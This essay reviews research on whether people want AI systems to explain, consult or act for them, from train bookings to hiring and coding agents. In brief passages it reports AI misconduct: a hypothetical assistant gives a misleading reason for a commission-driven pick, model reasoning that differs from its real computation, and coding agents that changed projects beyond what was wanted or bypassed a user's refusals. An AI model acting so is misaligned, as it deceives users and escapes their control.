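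Here an explanation is mostly a means to process control. The traveller learns that the assistant ranked trains by price, tells it she'd rather pay more than change trains, and gets the 8:05. "We chose the train that suits you best" would be no use to her, because it includes nothing she could alter.

The need is greater for decision subjects, such as the traveller when the railway's software rejects her claim for a two-hour delay. She needs to know which fact it relied on and which rule it applied. If she is told that the railway's records show the train arriving 20 minutes late and that refunds begin at 30, she knows she has to prove when it arrived. This may be why counterfactuals did relatively better with refused loans in Ramon and colleagues' experiments. Someone who was turned down might act on a list of changes that would have secured the loan, whereas someone who got it has no use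 for a list of changes that would have lost it.

### Personal data

Facebook users in the 2025 interviews often wanted an explanation because they suspected someone was watching them. One understood why he saw products he had repeatedly looked for on the site, but not how Facebook could show him things he had only discussed with a friend. Others feared Facebook was stealing their data. In the 2023 focus groups, participants wanted to know which data a particular recommendation was based on, why the company had collected that data and how well it protected it.

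An explanation of a recommendation can cover only part of this. The assistant can tell the traveller that it found her Tuesday meeting in her calendar, but she still wouldn't know whether the company behind the assistant sells her calendar to advertisers, and she might care about that much more.

Haque and colleagues describe many of the Facebook users' beliefs as misconceptions and expect explanations to ease their fears. Explanations might also confirm those fears. If an advert appeared because another company passed on a browsing record, an honest explanation will inform the user but probably won't make them happier.

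It is less clear how much detail people want about their own data. One focus group participant wanted charts summarising their browsing history. But Ramon and colleagues found that people preferred explanations for adverts to mention a category, such as sports websites, rather than name the sites. For loans, people preferred the more specific explanations. The researchers suggest that people think in more general terms early in a purchase, though they can't rule out other causes. People may also dislike reading a list of the websites they have visited.

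People also disagree about whether the use of their data matters. Vorm and Miller's participants disagreed most about the importance of asking whether the system had made the recommendation specifically for them or on some other basis, such as corporate profit. The largest group ranked this question second of 36. Of the two groups made up mostly of experts, one ranked it last and the other ranked it well above the middle.

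### Justifying a decision to someone else

Some people want explanations from AI systems because they have to explain decisions to others, though most writing on explanations considers only one person and one machine. One respondent in Keswani and colleagues' survey wanted human-like reasoning for "Student grading and parent meetings where I need to explain decisions". Another often had to present results to corporate stakeholders, and had learned that these stakeholders dislike "black box results" and distrust unfamiliar reasoning.

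These people may be satisfied with the recommendation themselves, but they need a reason that a third person will accept, which needn't be the one that convinced them. The traveller might choose the 7:20 because it leaves her time for breakfast in London, while her employer only wants to hear that it was the cheapest ticket. The explanation has to use the other person's criteria, so the assistant has to know who will be reading it.

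### How much explanation people want

A single message that served all these purposes would be very long. Most participants in the 2023 focus groups thought that too much information would make a system harder to understand. They wanted to choose whether an explanation appeared at all and to get more on request. One said, "I should be able to decide how much information is provided to me."

The groups then asked for the reasons for a recommendation, comparisons between options, details of data security, and other customers' reviews, with some assurance that the reviews were real. An individual might want only one or two of these, but a designer who met every request would have to build all of them and hide most of them most of the time.

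The Facebook users likewise wanted explanations that were short, free of technical terms and available on demand. One suggested explaining that the site recommends a group because the user belongs to a similar one that shares eight members.

Ramon and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since people generally preferred explanations with six factors to those with three, although the difference was not significant for refused loans for small sums. But a list of six items is still short, and the respondents had come to compare explanations, unlike people looking at their friends' photographs. Neither set of results establishes how much explanation a designer should provide. The interviewees also had to imagine explanations without seeing any, and a few reasonably replied that they couldn't know how they would react until they had used such a system.

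### Reasons like one's own

Keswani and colleagues think short, relevant explanations are not enough. They argue that many people want an AI system to reason the way those people would if they had enough time and information, especially when the stakes are high. The finding that 86.6% could imagine a situation where they would prefer human-like reasoning seems to support this claim, but imagining one such situation is easy.

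The researchers also asked which system people would rely on for each of 16 tasks, again assuming equal accuracy. A statistically significant majority chose the human-like system for only five. These involved moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical resources, parole or bail, and military targeting. Respondents leaned towards the system with foreign reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and spotting card fraud. They were least likely to care which system they had for forecasting the weather and scheduling meetings.

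The five may differ from the rest in that nobody can easily check the answers. People can check a rain forecast against the weather, but no later event will show which of two dying patients should have had the ventilator. In such a case, telling respondents that the three systems were equally accurate means little. They may have chosen human-like reasoning because they had no other sign of a good decision, not because they valued the likeness for itself.

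Many of the written answers also suggest that respondents conflated two of the systems. One wrote, "I would prefer to know the process it used to come to the conclusion", and many other answers were similar. But the system with foreign reasoning would also have described its process accurately. So part of the 86.6% is probably support for having an explanation of any kind.

Higher stakes also seem to increase people's desire for a clear explanation more than their desire for an AI that decides as they would. Respondents rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would affect their willingness to trust an AI, first for low-stakes uses, such as choosing a film, and then for high-stakes ones, such as choosing a medical treatment. Ratings rose most for giving a clear explanation (0.80 points) and least for deciding as the respondent would (0.37 points).

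Survey respondents also ranked six systems for making life-and-death decisions in a driverless car and in allocating kidneys. Their first choice was a system with human-like reasoning that they could modify. They also tended to rank human-like reasoning that they couldn't modify above foreign reasoning that they could, provided both were easy to understand. But they were told that the human-like system's reasoning closely mirrored how they would want to decide, so there was little for them to modify.

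### Whether anyone reads the explanation, and whether it is true

People who say they want explanations don't always open them. In Tran and colleagues' study, between 56% and 71% of participants clicked to see the explanation, depending on what the system recommended and what kind of explanation it offered. The rate did not differ significantly between restaurants, tours and places to live, although choosing a home should call for more care than choosing a restaurant. Nor did it differ significantly between men and women or between Vietnamese and European participants.

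About 94% of the participants were students who received course credit, and none of them was going to rent the flat. Some may have clicked out of curiosity about the experiment, and others may have skipped an explanation they would have read with a deposit at stake. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often people would click in ordinary use. In the housing version, a third of those who skipped the explanation said they were satisfied with the recommendation, which was the most common reason. This fits the idea that people want an explanation to be available more than they want to read it each time, though participants chose their reason from a prewritten list.

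Those who did click could not tell whether the explanation they read was true. In one version of the restaurant system, the explanation was that the recommended place was the most similar to one they had picked earlier. In fact, the software had chosen at random from a list of restaurants with suitable food, prices and quality. Tran and colleagues disclose this, and it was a reasonable shortcut for a trial system. But participants who used the tour version found this kind of explanation the easiest to understand, so an explanation's clarity is not good evidence that it is true.

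The problem extends beyond trial systems. Keswani and colleagues point out that many methods for explaining complex models work after the fact and can't fully account for how a model produced its output. They also cite Barez and colleagues (2025), who found that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out often differs from the computation that produces their answers. More than half of Keswani and colleagues' respondents rated truthful explanations as essential or very desirable for the car and the kidneys, but few of them could have recognized when a plausible explanation was untrue.

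How much it matters that an explanation gives the real reason depends on what the person wants to use it for. Suppose an assistant recommends the 7:20 train because the railway pays the assistant's maker a commission, and tells the traveller that it is the cheapest train arriving before noon. She can check that this is true, which will satisfy her employer. But she will also expect the assistant to recommend the cheapest train next week, when the commission may be on a more expensive one, and if she asks it to give less weight to price, its recommendation will not change.

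## The case that people care more about results and effort

People who think results come first can accept that many survey respondents ask for consultation and explanations, and still doubt that those respondents would give up anything to get them. The traveller would like her assistant to ask what she wants and explain its reasons, but she might choose a silent one if it found better trains.

Everyday behaviour gives this view some support. Drivers follow satellite navigation through unfamiliar towns without asking why it avoids the ring road, and patients let a pharmacist choose the brand of a medicine. They want to arrive or get better, and will usually give up their say if they can do so without it. If this view is right, we would expect people to give up their say more readily when a lot depends on the result, because a worse result would then do them more harm.

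### Accuracy against explanation

Researchers have mostly tested the idea by making people trade explanation for accuracy, since the most accurate AI models are often the hardest to explain. Between 2019 and 2021, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain, which they describe in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

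In the first studies, participants rated how important it was that people could understand an AI's decisions, assuming that the AI was accurate, so they didn't have to give anything up in return. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median was 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that only made recommendations and systems that made decisions. In a later study, the average rating was above 3.7 even for models that were right 90% of the time.

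In two studies with 112 and 1,344 participants, Nussberger and colleagues asked people to trade off accuracy against explainability. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse, for five uses that included giving out vaccines and hiring staff. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high, for example when the vaccine was for a deadly flu rather than a mild one.

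High stakes had also raised the ratings for explanation in the earlier studies. Both findings fit the view that results come first, though they seem to conflict. When a decision matters more, people want both a better decision and a better way to check it, but they choose the better decision if they can't have both.

The preference was modest, though. In the larger study, the average answer was only 0.32 points from the neutral midpoint. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so many answers probably favoured explanation. Stakes also had an extremely small effect in that study. The slider was bound to pull people towards accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well anyone understands it. The researchers acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it seem more valuable.

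*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear expert witnesses and discuss a policy question before they vote. The 36 jurors, in Manchester and Coventry, spent five days on the question in February 2019, rather than the seconds it takes to move a slider. They chose between three systems for each of four uses.

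| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One juror said of a kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job. An applicant who learns why she failed can also do better next time. Some jurors similarly wanted offenders to know which factors to work on.

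The jurors' votes support the results-first view in medicine and count against it in recruitment and criminal justice. Part of the difference may come from the witnesses. For the medical uses, jurors heard from a support worker for people who have had strokes and from a patient waiting for a kidney, who is a persuasive witness for accuracy because they need the transplant to work. For the other two uses, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts.

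### How a conjoint survey infers a preference

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, found nearly the opposite in medicine. They gave 1,027 Danish adults a conjoint survey in which each person made 12 choices among three hospital AI systems, with the option to choose none. The systems varied in six features, including how well they performed, how explainable their decisions were, and whether the doctor or the system was responsible.

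Suppose two of the systems differ only in performance and explanation. The values below are the averages that Ploug and colleagues estimated.

| Feature | System A | Value | System B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | As explainable as a doctor's decision | 1.106 | No explanation available | −0.836 |
| Performance | As good as a doctor's decision | −0.319 | Significantly better than a doctor's decision | 0.267 |
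| Total | | 0.787 | | −0.569 |

A respondent who picks A gives up a better diagnosis to get an explanation. One choice reveals little, but the respondents made more than 12,000, and software looked for the values that best reproduced those choices. If respondents keep choosing systems with an explanation even when those systems perform worse, the value of an explanation has to be high.

To predict a choice, a researcher adds up the values for each system. A's total is 1.356 higher than B's. In the standard model for such surveys, someone choosing between only these two has a 1/(1 + e^−1.356) chance of picking A, or about 80%. This figure is rough because it assumes everyone has average tastes.

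Researchers usually calculate a feature's weight by dividing the difference between its best and worst values by the sum of those differences for all features. The difference is 1.942 out of 7.898 for explanation, or 25%, and 0.586 for performance, or 7%. Ploug and colleagues report 27.3% and 6.6%, which match a calculation that uses only each feature's highest value. With either method, explanation counts for more than three times as much as performance.

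Responsibility mattered most, at 46.8%. It had a value of 1.900 if the doctor was responsible for the decision and −1.900 if the system was. If A made the system responsible and B left the doctor responsible, these respondents would strongly prefer B. So they would give up an explanation for a better diagnosis, but much more readily to keep a doctor responsible.

These findings are weaker evidence against the view that results come first than they appear, because every system in the survey performed at least as well as a doctor. In a conjoint survey, a feature's weight depends on the range the researcher offers. If every train to London cost between £41 and £43, for example, price would seem hardly to matter to travellers. Ploug and colleagues left out worse systems because they didn't expect hospitals to adopt them, and they acknowledge that including them would probably have changed the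 weight of performance. Their survey does show that people weren't very interested in accuracy beyond their doctor's if it meant giving up other things they wanted.

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, gave an adapted version of the survey to 596 people in Singapore in 2023. Explanation had a weight of 27.7%, close to the Danish figure, and performance about 9% among both men and women. Similar results from two such different countries are reassuring, but the worst system in the Singapore survey was again as good as a doctor, so its results have the same limitation.

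### Hospital patients in 43 countries

In the largest survey to offer a choice between explanation and accuracy, patients also favoured explanation. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) covers 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals who filled in a questionnaire between February and November 2023. The sample was not random, because staff handed out the forms or displayed them in places such as waiting rooms. About half of the patients were in radiology departments.

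One item read "Suppose an AI makes a diagnosis. What would you prefer?" and had two answers. Of those who replied, 70.2% chose "A high degree of accuracy, the decision path is clearly comprehensible (explainable AI)". The other 29.8% chose "A higher accuracy, the decision path however, is not comprehensible". On every continent, a majority chose the first answer, from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America.

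Another item began "Suppose an AI has about the same accuracy as doctors" and asked which arrangement patients would prefer for a diagnosis. Most (72.9%) chose "AI and physicians make the diagnosis together. Physicians make the final decision". Another 13.6% wanted doctors and AI to have equal authority, 6.6% wanted doctors to work alone, 4.4% wanted the AI to work alone, and 2.5% wanted the AI to have the final say. As in the Cologne survey of patients due for scans, none of the options let patients decide for themselves.

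Because the AI and the doctors were equally accurate, a patient who cared only about results could also have chosen to leave the doctors in charge. A better test is another statement in the questionnaire, "I would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for me," which 42.9% of patients agreed with and 29.9% disagreed with.

Only 26% of patients in very poor health agreed with the statement, compared with 50% of those in very good health. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people hand over decisions more readily when more depends on the result. Perhaps very ill patients doubted that the level of accuracy assumed in the statement would apply to them.

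### Why the answers differ

The studies offered people very different amounts of accuracy in return for giving up an explanation.

| Study | Accuracy with an explanation | Accuracy without one | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nussberger and colleagues | None | Complete | Accuracy, by a small margin on average |
| van der Veer and colleagues | Below a human expert's | Above a human expert's | Accuracy in medicine, but not in recruitment or criminal justice |
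| Ploug and colleagues | As good as a doctor's | Significantly better than a doctor's | Explanation |
| Busch and colleagues | High | Higher | Explanation |

In medicine, at least, people seem willing to give up an explanation for a large gain in accuracy but not for a small one. People treat most things they value this way, so asking which matters more is not very useful without specifying the size of the gain. The studies also differ in other ways, such as whether people had five days to think, so a proper test would vary the gain from one to thirty percentage points within a single group of people.

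The wording probably also matters. Patients in the 43-country survey had to guess how far "a higher accuracy" exceeded "a high degree of accuracy", and Busch and colleagues describe the difference as slight. A patient who would give up one correct diagnosis in a hundred for an explanation might not give up ten. Busch and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier US study in which only 42% of patients were uncomfortable with a highly accurate AI diagnosis that lacked an explanation. Many people might like an explanation without being uncomfortable if they don't get one.

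It also matters who benefits from an accurate decision. An accurate stroke diagnosis helps the patient, while an accurate shortlist mainly helps the employer. The jurors that van der Veer and colleagues studied said that AI would improve a recruitment company's reputation without necessarily benefiting applicants. The traveller may not care why her assistant chose the 7:20 as long as it keeps finding good trains, but she will want to know why the railway refused her refund, even if its software rarely makes mistakes.

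Nussberger and colleagues found no difference in attitudes to explanation between people who imagined being the patient and those who imagined being responsible for the decision. But that experiment was exploratory, and a patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, whereas an employer and a rejected applicant share fewer goals.

All of these researchers asked people to assume that accuracy and explanation conflict, which isn't always true. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that relatively simple models can match complex ones on some medical problems, so nobody has to choose between accuracy and explanation in those cases. The British juries, the Danish survey and the seven studies also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so most participants probably had little experience with such AI systems and had never asked one a follow-up question.

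### Handing over the decision

A person who gives up an explanation may still make the decision herself. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen tested whether people would also give up the decision. The abstract reports 841 participants across three experiments, but the samples listed in the paper (211, 210 and 210) add up to 631.

In the first experiment, British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each had an expected return of either 3% or 21%, and each either waited for the participant's approval or invested the money automatically. The algorithm's expected return accounted for about 26% of the variation in people's answers, and whether it waited for approval accounted for about 1%. The figures for the human expert were 20% and 2%.

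In the second experiment, participants had £1 of real money to invest. The return mattered about as much as before, and the right to approve the investment had no significant effect.

In the third experiment, participants chose who should find them a dating match. The expert and the algorithm were each either 75% or 95% accurate, and again either left the final decision to the participant or didn't. This time control counted for more than accuracy. For the algorithm, control accounted for 15% of the variation and accuracy for 10%.

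These results are good evidence that people will hand over some decisions for a better result, but the experiments made it easy to hand over decisions about money. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, while the gap in accuracy between the dating services was much smaller. Part of the contrast between investing and dating may therefore come from the size of the gains on offer. In the experiment with real money, the difference in expected profit was only 18 pence, and few people would have strong feelings about who invests a pound for them.

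The experiments also gave participants control only through approval requests. Nobody asked them how much risk they wanted to take or what they looked for in a partner, so the experiments can't show whether people would give up a say in those things for a better result.

In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe a survey of about 4,000 people that offers broader evidence on what people want from a decision-maker. Each respondent read about one of four decisions, such as a bank loan or a traffic fine. They started with either a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker and could switch to the other.

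When the algorithm offered a lower cost or a greater benefit, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when the algorithm and the human were equal. When one option made many mistakes and the other made few, 74% picked the more accurate one. A better price partly made up for mistakes. When the price was the same, 26% chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy, and 42% did when the algorithm's price was better. Speed had a smaller effect, with 57% choosing a faster algorithm and 48% choosing one that was no faster than the human.

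About 60% of respondents kept the decision-maker they started with. They may have wanted to save effort, or may not have minded much either way. A small majority wanted a human to decide about the traffic fine, which involved the most money. The survey shows that people judge a decision-maker by cost, accuracy and speed. But respondents had no say in the decision whichever option they picked, so the survey doesn't show whether people would give up a decision of their own to have it made more cheaply, accurately or quickly.

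Experiments with robots come closer to that. Gombolay and colleagues reported in 2015 that people working in teams with a robot preferred to let it assign the work, which it also did better than they did. This is probably the most favourable case for handing over a decision, because everyone can see when a job finishes sooner, and few people would take the division of tasks in a laboratory personally. A factory worker who got the dullest tasks every day for a year might want to have a say again in how the work is assigned.

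People don't always choose the better result, either, as the players' preference for an advisor over a delegate in *Choose Your Agent* suggests.

The evidence about effort is thinner than the evidence about results. Participants in these studies never had to answer a long series of questions and then say whether the better outcome had been worth the effort. Users' decisions to switch off approval requests are more direct evidence of how burdensome they find being asked.

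### Advisers who leave the choice to the client

People may think less of an adviser who lets them decide. In 2020, Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig reported six experiments in which 3,867 participants rated human advisers. Participants rated advisers who left the choice to the person seeking advice as less competent and less helpful than those who gave firmer advice. If people judge software the same way, an assistant that shows the traveller two trains and tells her to pick one may seem unable to identify the better one.

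People may well not judge software the way they judge a doctor. They go to a doctor for her judgement, so if she won't give it, they may suspect that she has none or is avoiding blame. A list of trains on a phone raises no such suspicion, because timetables have always listed options without recommending one. In Wiesenfeld and Nov's comparison, people preferred to get options without a recommendation when the source was an AI.

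A doctor who recommends an operation takes on some of the responsibility for it. That may be much of why the advice helps a patient who dreads making the wrong choice. Software can't relieve her of responsibility in the same way, and the Danish respondents strongly preferred systems that left responsibility with the doctor.

An assistant can consult people and still give firm advice. It can ask a traveller whether she minds changing trains and then tell her to take the 7:20. It would avoid looking clueless, and asking would probably improve its recommendation.

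The findings about human advisers may apply more closely to chatbots than to timetables. Someone who spends five minutes describing a problem to a chatbot and is then told the decision is up to her could reasonably feel she has wasted her time. If a friendly name and a first-person pronoun make people more willing to take an AI's advice, they may also make people more disappointed when it offers none.

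## The case for asking only about some decisions

On the selective view, people want a say where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, or where the right answer depends on their own taste, and they would rather be left alone otherwise. A patient who wants her surgeon to talk through an operation with her may be happy for the hospital's software to pick the time of her blood test. A traveller would like her assistant to check with her before it buys a non-refundable £300 ticket or picks her seat for a nine-hour journey, but she doesn't want it to ask whether to save the receipt as a PDF.

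People who care a great deal about control may have more control over the things they care about if an assistant asks them fewer questions. Someone who has already answered forty trivial questions will probably answer the next one without reading it, even if it concerns a £300 ticket.

If the view is right, the same people should want to make some decisions themselves and leave others to the AI system, and those decisions should differ in cost, reversibility or how much they depend on taste.

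### Pilots and cockpit automation

For *Automation management strategies* (2000), Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about ways of sharing work with cockpit automation. Under "management by consent", the automation can't act until the pilot explicitly agrees, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Under "management by exception", it can start an action on its own, and the pilot steps in only to stop it. The survey also asked about full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent and gave control as their main reason.

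The pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when the task was less critical, when their workload was high and when they were short of time. The selective view predicts the first effect. The other two fit that view less well, because pilots are often busiest when a mistake would be most dangerous. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, notes that automation tends to reduce workload during cruise, when it is already low, and increase it during departure and arrival, when it is already high. Pilots who want fewer requests when they are busy may therefore in effect want fewer when they are near the ground.

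Questions are more of a burden when people are busy, but the answers are just as important. The traveller has the same problem if her assistant needs a decision about a £300 ticket while she is running for a connection. So a system that asks selectively has to consider both how busy the person is and what is at stake, and the two can conflict.

The pilots stated these preferences in a survey, and they are unusual users because they are responsible for the lives of everyone on board. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point, which may be why they wanted it to wait. Many reported that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. People who aren't sure they can stop a system have less reason to accept one that acts unless they stop it.

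### Hiring, diagnosis and the arrival of ChatGPT

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, compared a wider range of decisions. They asked the same questions of two samples chosen to represent the Swiss population, 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT launched. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven decisions, from spotting fake news to releasing prisoners. The table gives the share of respondents who chose each option, averaged across the seven decisions.

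| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

People wanted the most human control over releasing prisoners, stopping a patient's therapy, hiring and medical diagnosis. Baumann and colleagues report that in 2023 about 40% wanted only humans involved in such decisions. The share was probably lower for diagnosis, because even among the least educated respondents, who tended to be the most sceptical, it was only 30.9%.

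Respondents also accepted AI more readily for diagnosis than for deciding which job applicants to interview based on their CVs. A wrong diagnosis is more likely to kill someone than a missed interview, so the harm a mistake can do doesn't explain this preference. Defenders of selective asking can reply that judging a CV is more subjective than reading a scan, and Baumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted algorithms less with subjective tasks. That may well be the reason, but defenders who can appeal to harm, reversibility or subjectivity can explain almost any ranking after the fact.

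The change between 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain this way. Demand for human control rose significantly in five of the seven scenarios, including loans and insurance premiums, but a wrong insurance premium did no more harm in 2023 than in 2022. People's opinion of AI had presumably changed, perhaps because of news stories about chatbots inventing facts, though the survey can't show the cause.

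The size of the change also varied by language. The share who wanted humans alone to decide about stopping a therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers. A Geneva hospital that had drawn up a list of decisions to leave to humans in 2022 would have needed a new list within eighteen months.

These figures show only where people want a human in charge, because no answer option gave the person affected a say. The same was true of the patient surveys in Cologne and in 43 countries.

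### What programmers let agents do

Programmers who use coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their computers, have more experience than most people of being asked for permission by AI. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The table shows some of their answers.

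| Request | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read something without changing it | More likely to allow | 98.1% |
| Act inside an isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82.2% |
| Act within clear limits | More likely to allow | 81.3% |
| Delete files | Less likely to allow | 69.2% |
| Do something that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67.3% |
| Use sensitive data | Would never allow | 61.7% |
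| Use email or other personal information | Would never allow | 58.9% |
| Act with full administrator rights | Would never allow | 56.1% |
| Delete files | Would never allow | 23.4% |

These answers suggest that an agent learns more by asking before it deletes something than by asking to read an ordinary file or access sensitive data. Most respondents were wary of deletion, but fewer than a quarter ruled it out. A request to read an ordinary file will nearly always get a yes, and most of these people would refuse a request for sensitive data.

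It is harder to decide in advance whether an AI's request fits the task, because that depends on what the person has just asked for. Deleting a folder is sensible if she asked the AI to clear out old test files, but alarming if she asked it to correct a spelling mistake. One interviewee was likely to approve a request that made sense for the task and would probably decline one that seemed unrelated.

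The evidence on reversibility comes mostly from the interviews. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete an entire hard drive, kept backups and used Git, a tool that stores earlier versions of files, so that mistakes could be undone. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether an action can be undone and how. The advice is sensible and fits people's caution about deletion, but a few interviews can't show how much reversibility matters to programmers in general.

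Some people don't want selective asking. In the survey, 22.4% preferred a request every time, while 20.6% approved requests by default. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media, so these shares may not hold for other programmers, and are even less likely to hold for people buying train tickets.

### Personal data

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. When the assistant was about to pass a piece of their data to another service, participants could tell it to always share the data, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it.

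On average, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%. In the remaining cases, more than half of the total, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time, even though the exercise was meant to teach it to decide without them. This is some support for asking first, but the participants never had to answer the later questions they requested.

Their answers depended on the subject. They chose "always" 55.6% of the time for entertainment and 22.2% for finance. Their answers also depended on the kind of data. For travel, they chose "always" 43.9% of the time when the assistant used their calendar, but only 17.8% when it fetched documents such as passport scans from their online file storage. Participants refused to share their social security number in 46.3% of cases where the task needed it. A single rule for travel would therefore treat a meeting time and a passport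 alike, which many of these people would not want.

Older participants chose "always" less often, and those who knew AI better and used it more were more willing to share data. Wu and colleagues also found that people became more cautious after seeing the assistant make mistakes. When it asked for data that the task didn't need, the share of participants who never chose "always" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%.

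### Giving advice and taking action

How much people want a say also depends on what the AI system will do with its answer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain three AI advisers and matched the advisers' replies to each participant's answers on a values questionnaire. Participants read what each adviser recommended in eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

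Participants then chose which adviser, if any, they would consult on new tasks, let draft a message for them to review, or let act on their behalf. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting one and 38% of choices about letting one act for them. One adviser had consistently recommended what the participant's values favoured, and for reasons that matched those values, so a clash of values does not obviously explain the refusals.

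In the dilemmas, people most wanted to ask the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked it in 40% of choices, more often than the adviser that agreed with them on everything. When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured. Perhaps people welcome a challenge while they are still making up their minds, but find it less useful from something that will act for them. If so, an assistant should not treat a user's enjoyment of its advice as permission to carry it out.

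Although refusals tripled, participants still picked an adviser to act for them in 62% of choices. The tasks were hypothetical, so participants didn't face the consequences of a mistake, such as having to explain a badly worded message to a friend. The results also fit more than one explanation. People who want to be asked only about some decisions may refuse because the adviser could do something they can't undo, while people who want to be asked first may refuse because it takes away their final say.

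### How a system can choose when to ask

The simplest method is for the designer to fix the categories. For example, an assistant might always ask before spending money but never before searching. This takes no effort from the user, but the designer has to guess what she cares about. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that refuses to send passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel agency and would not satisfy someone who never wants to share her passport details.

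Standing rules let users choose which decisions the system asks them about. Of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, six let people write rules in ordinary language. Others offer set choices or templates, and one lets users write rules as program code. Code can express almost any rule exactly, but few people will write it for a task like buying a train ticket. Ordinary language is easier, but a rule like "don't spend too much" leaves the system to work out whether £64 is too much. Some people also put the decision off. In an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues cite, participants set most of their rules to "ask".

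A system can also predict what the user would say. Five of the 21 proposals predict this from the context, which usually includes the user's request. If she asks for a train ticket, such a system might infer that it can give the railway her name but not her medical records. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system by Shukla and colleagues that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for more input.

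Wu and colleagues tested how well such predictions work. Their model combined a person's earlier choices with those of similar participants, and predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any of the person's own choices, it predicted 66.9% correctly, and adding their answers on one to four earlier tasks improved this by 10.8%. When the model made only confident predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time but left at least a quarter of decisions unpredicted. An assistant could ask the user about only those remaining decisions.

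An accuracy of 85.1% still means about one mistake in seven. Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, so revealing someone's bank password against her wishes counts no more than withholding the name of her favourite film.

People were also least consistent where mistakes would do the most harm. About 85% of participants chose to share either all of their data or none of it in entertainment and in smart home devices, but only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel. A person's past answers are therefore a better guide to whether an assistant may use her film ratings than to whether it may use her bank details.

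Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in these systems: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. None of the 21 systems fully achieved all three. The five commercial agents they tried tended towards one of two extremes. Some sent frequent approval requests, while others relied on an AI reviewer that users could barely see into or control. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote web browser that ChatGPT operated in its agent mode.

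The commercial agents had one advantage over most of the proposals in that users could change their permissions later. The Swiss survey suggests that many people would want to.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

A rule reflects only what the person thought of when she made it. A traveller who lets her assistant buy anything under £50 is thinking about price, but the assistant may buy a £12 ticket for the wrong day without asking her. If people can't foresee which cases will matter, their rules and past answers won't reliably identify those cases.

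Several of the programmers had run into this problem. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, which it had permission to do but the programmer hadn't wanted. Another programmer refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and tried a different approach, and the programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out an entire approach as well as a single action.

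Olson describes a similar problem in aircraft. When a pilot entered a new landing runway, some flight computers deleted the altitude limits for the descent, because their designers assumed a new runway would need a new descent plan. But if the new runway was alongside the old one, air traffic controllers expected the pilot to keep to the old limits. The computer had no way to ask whether to keep the limits, and pilots often did not notice that they were gone.

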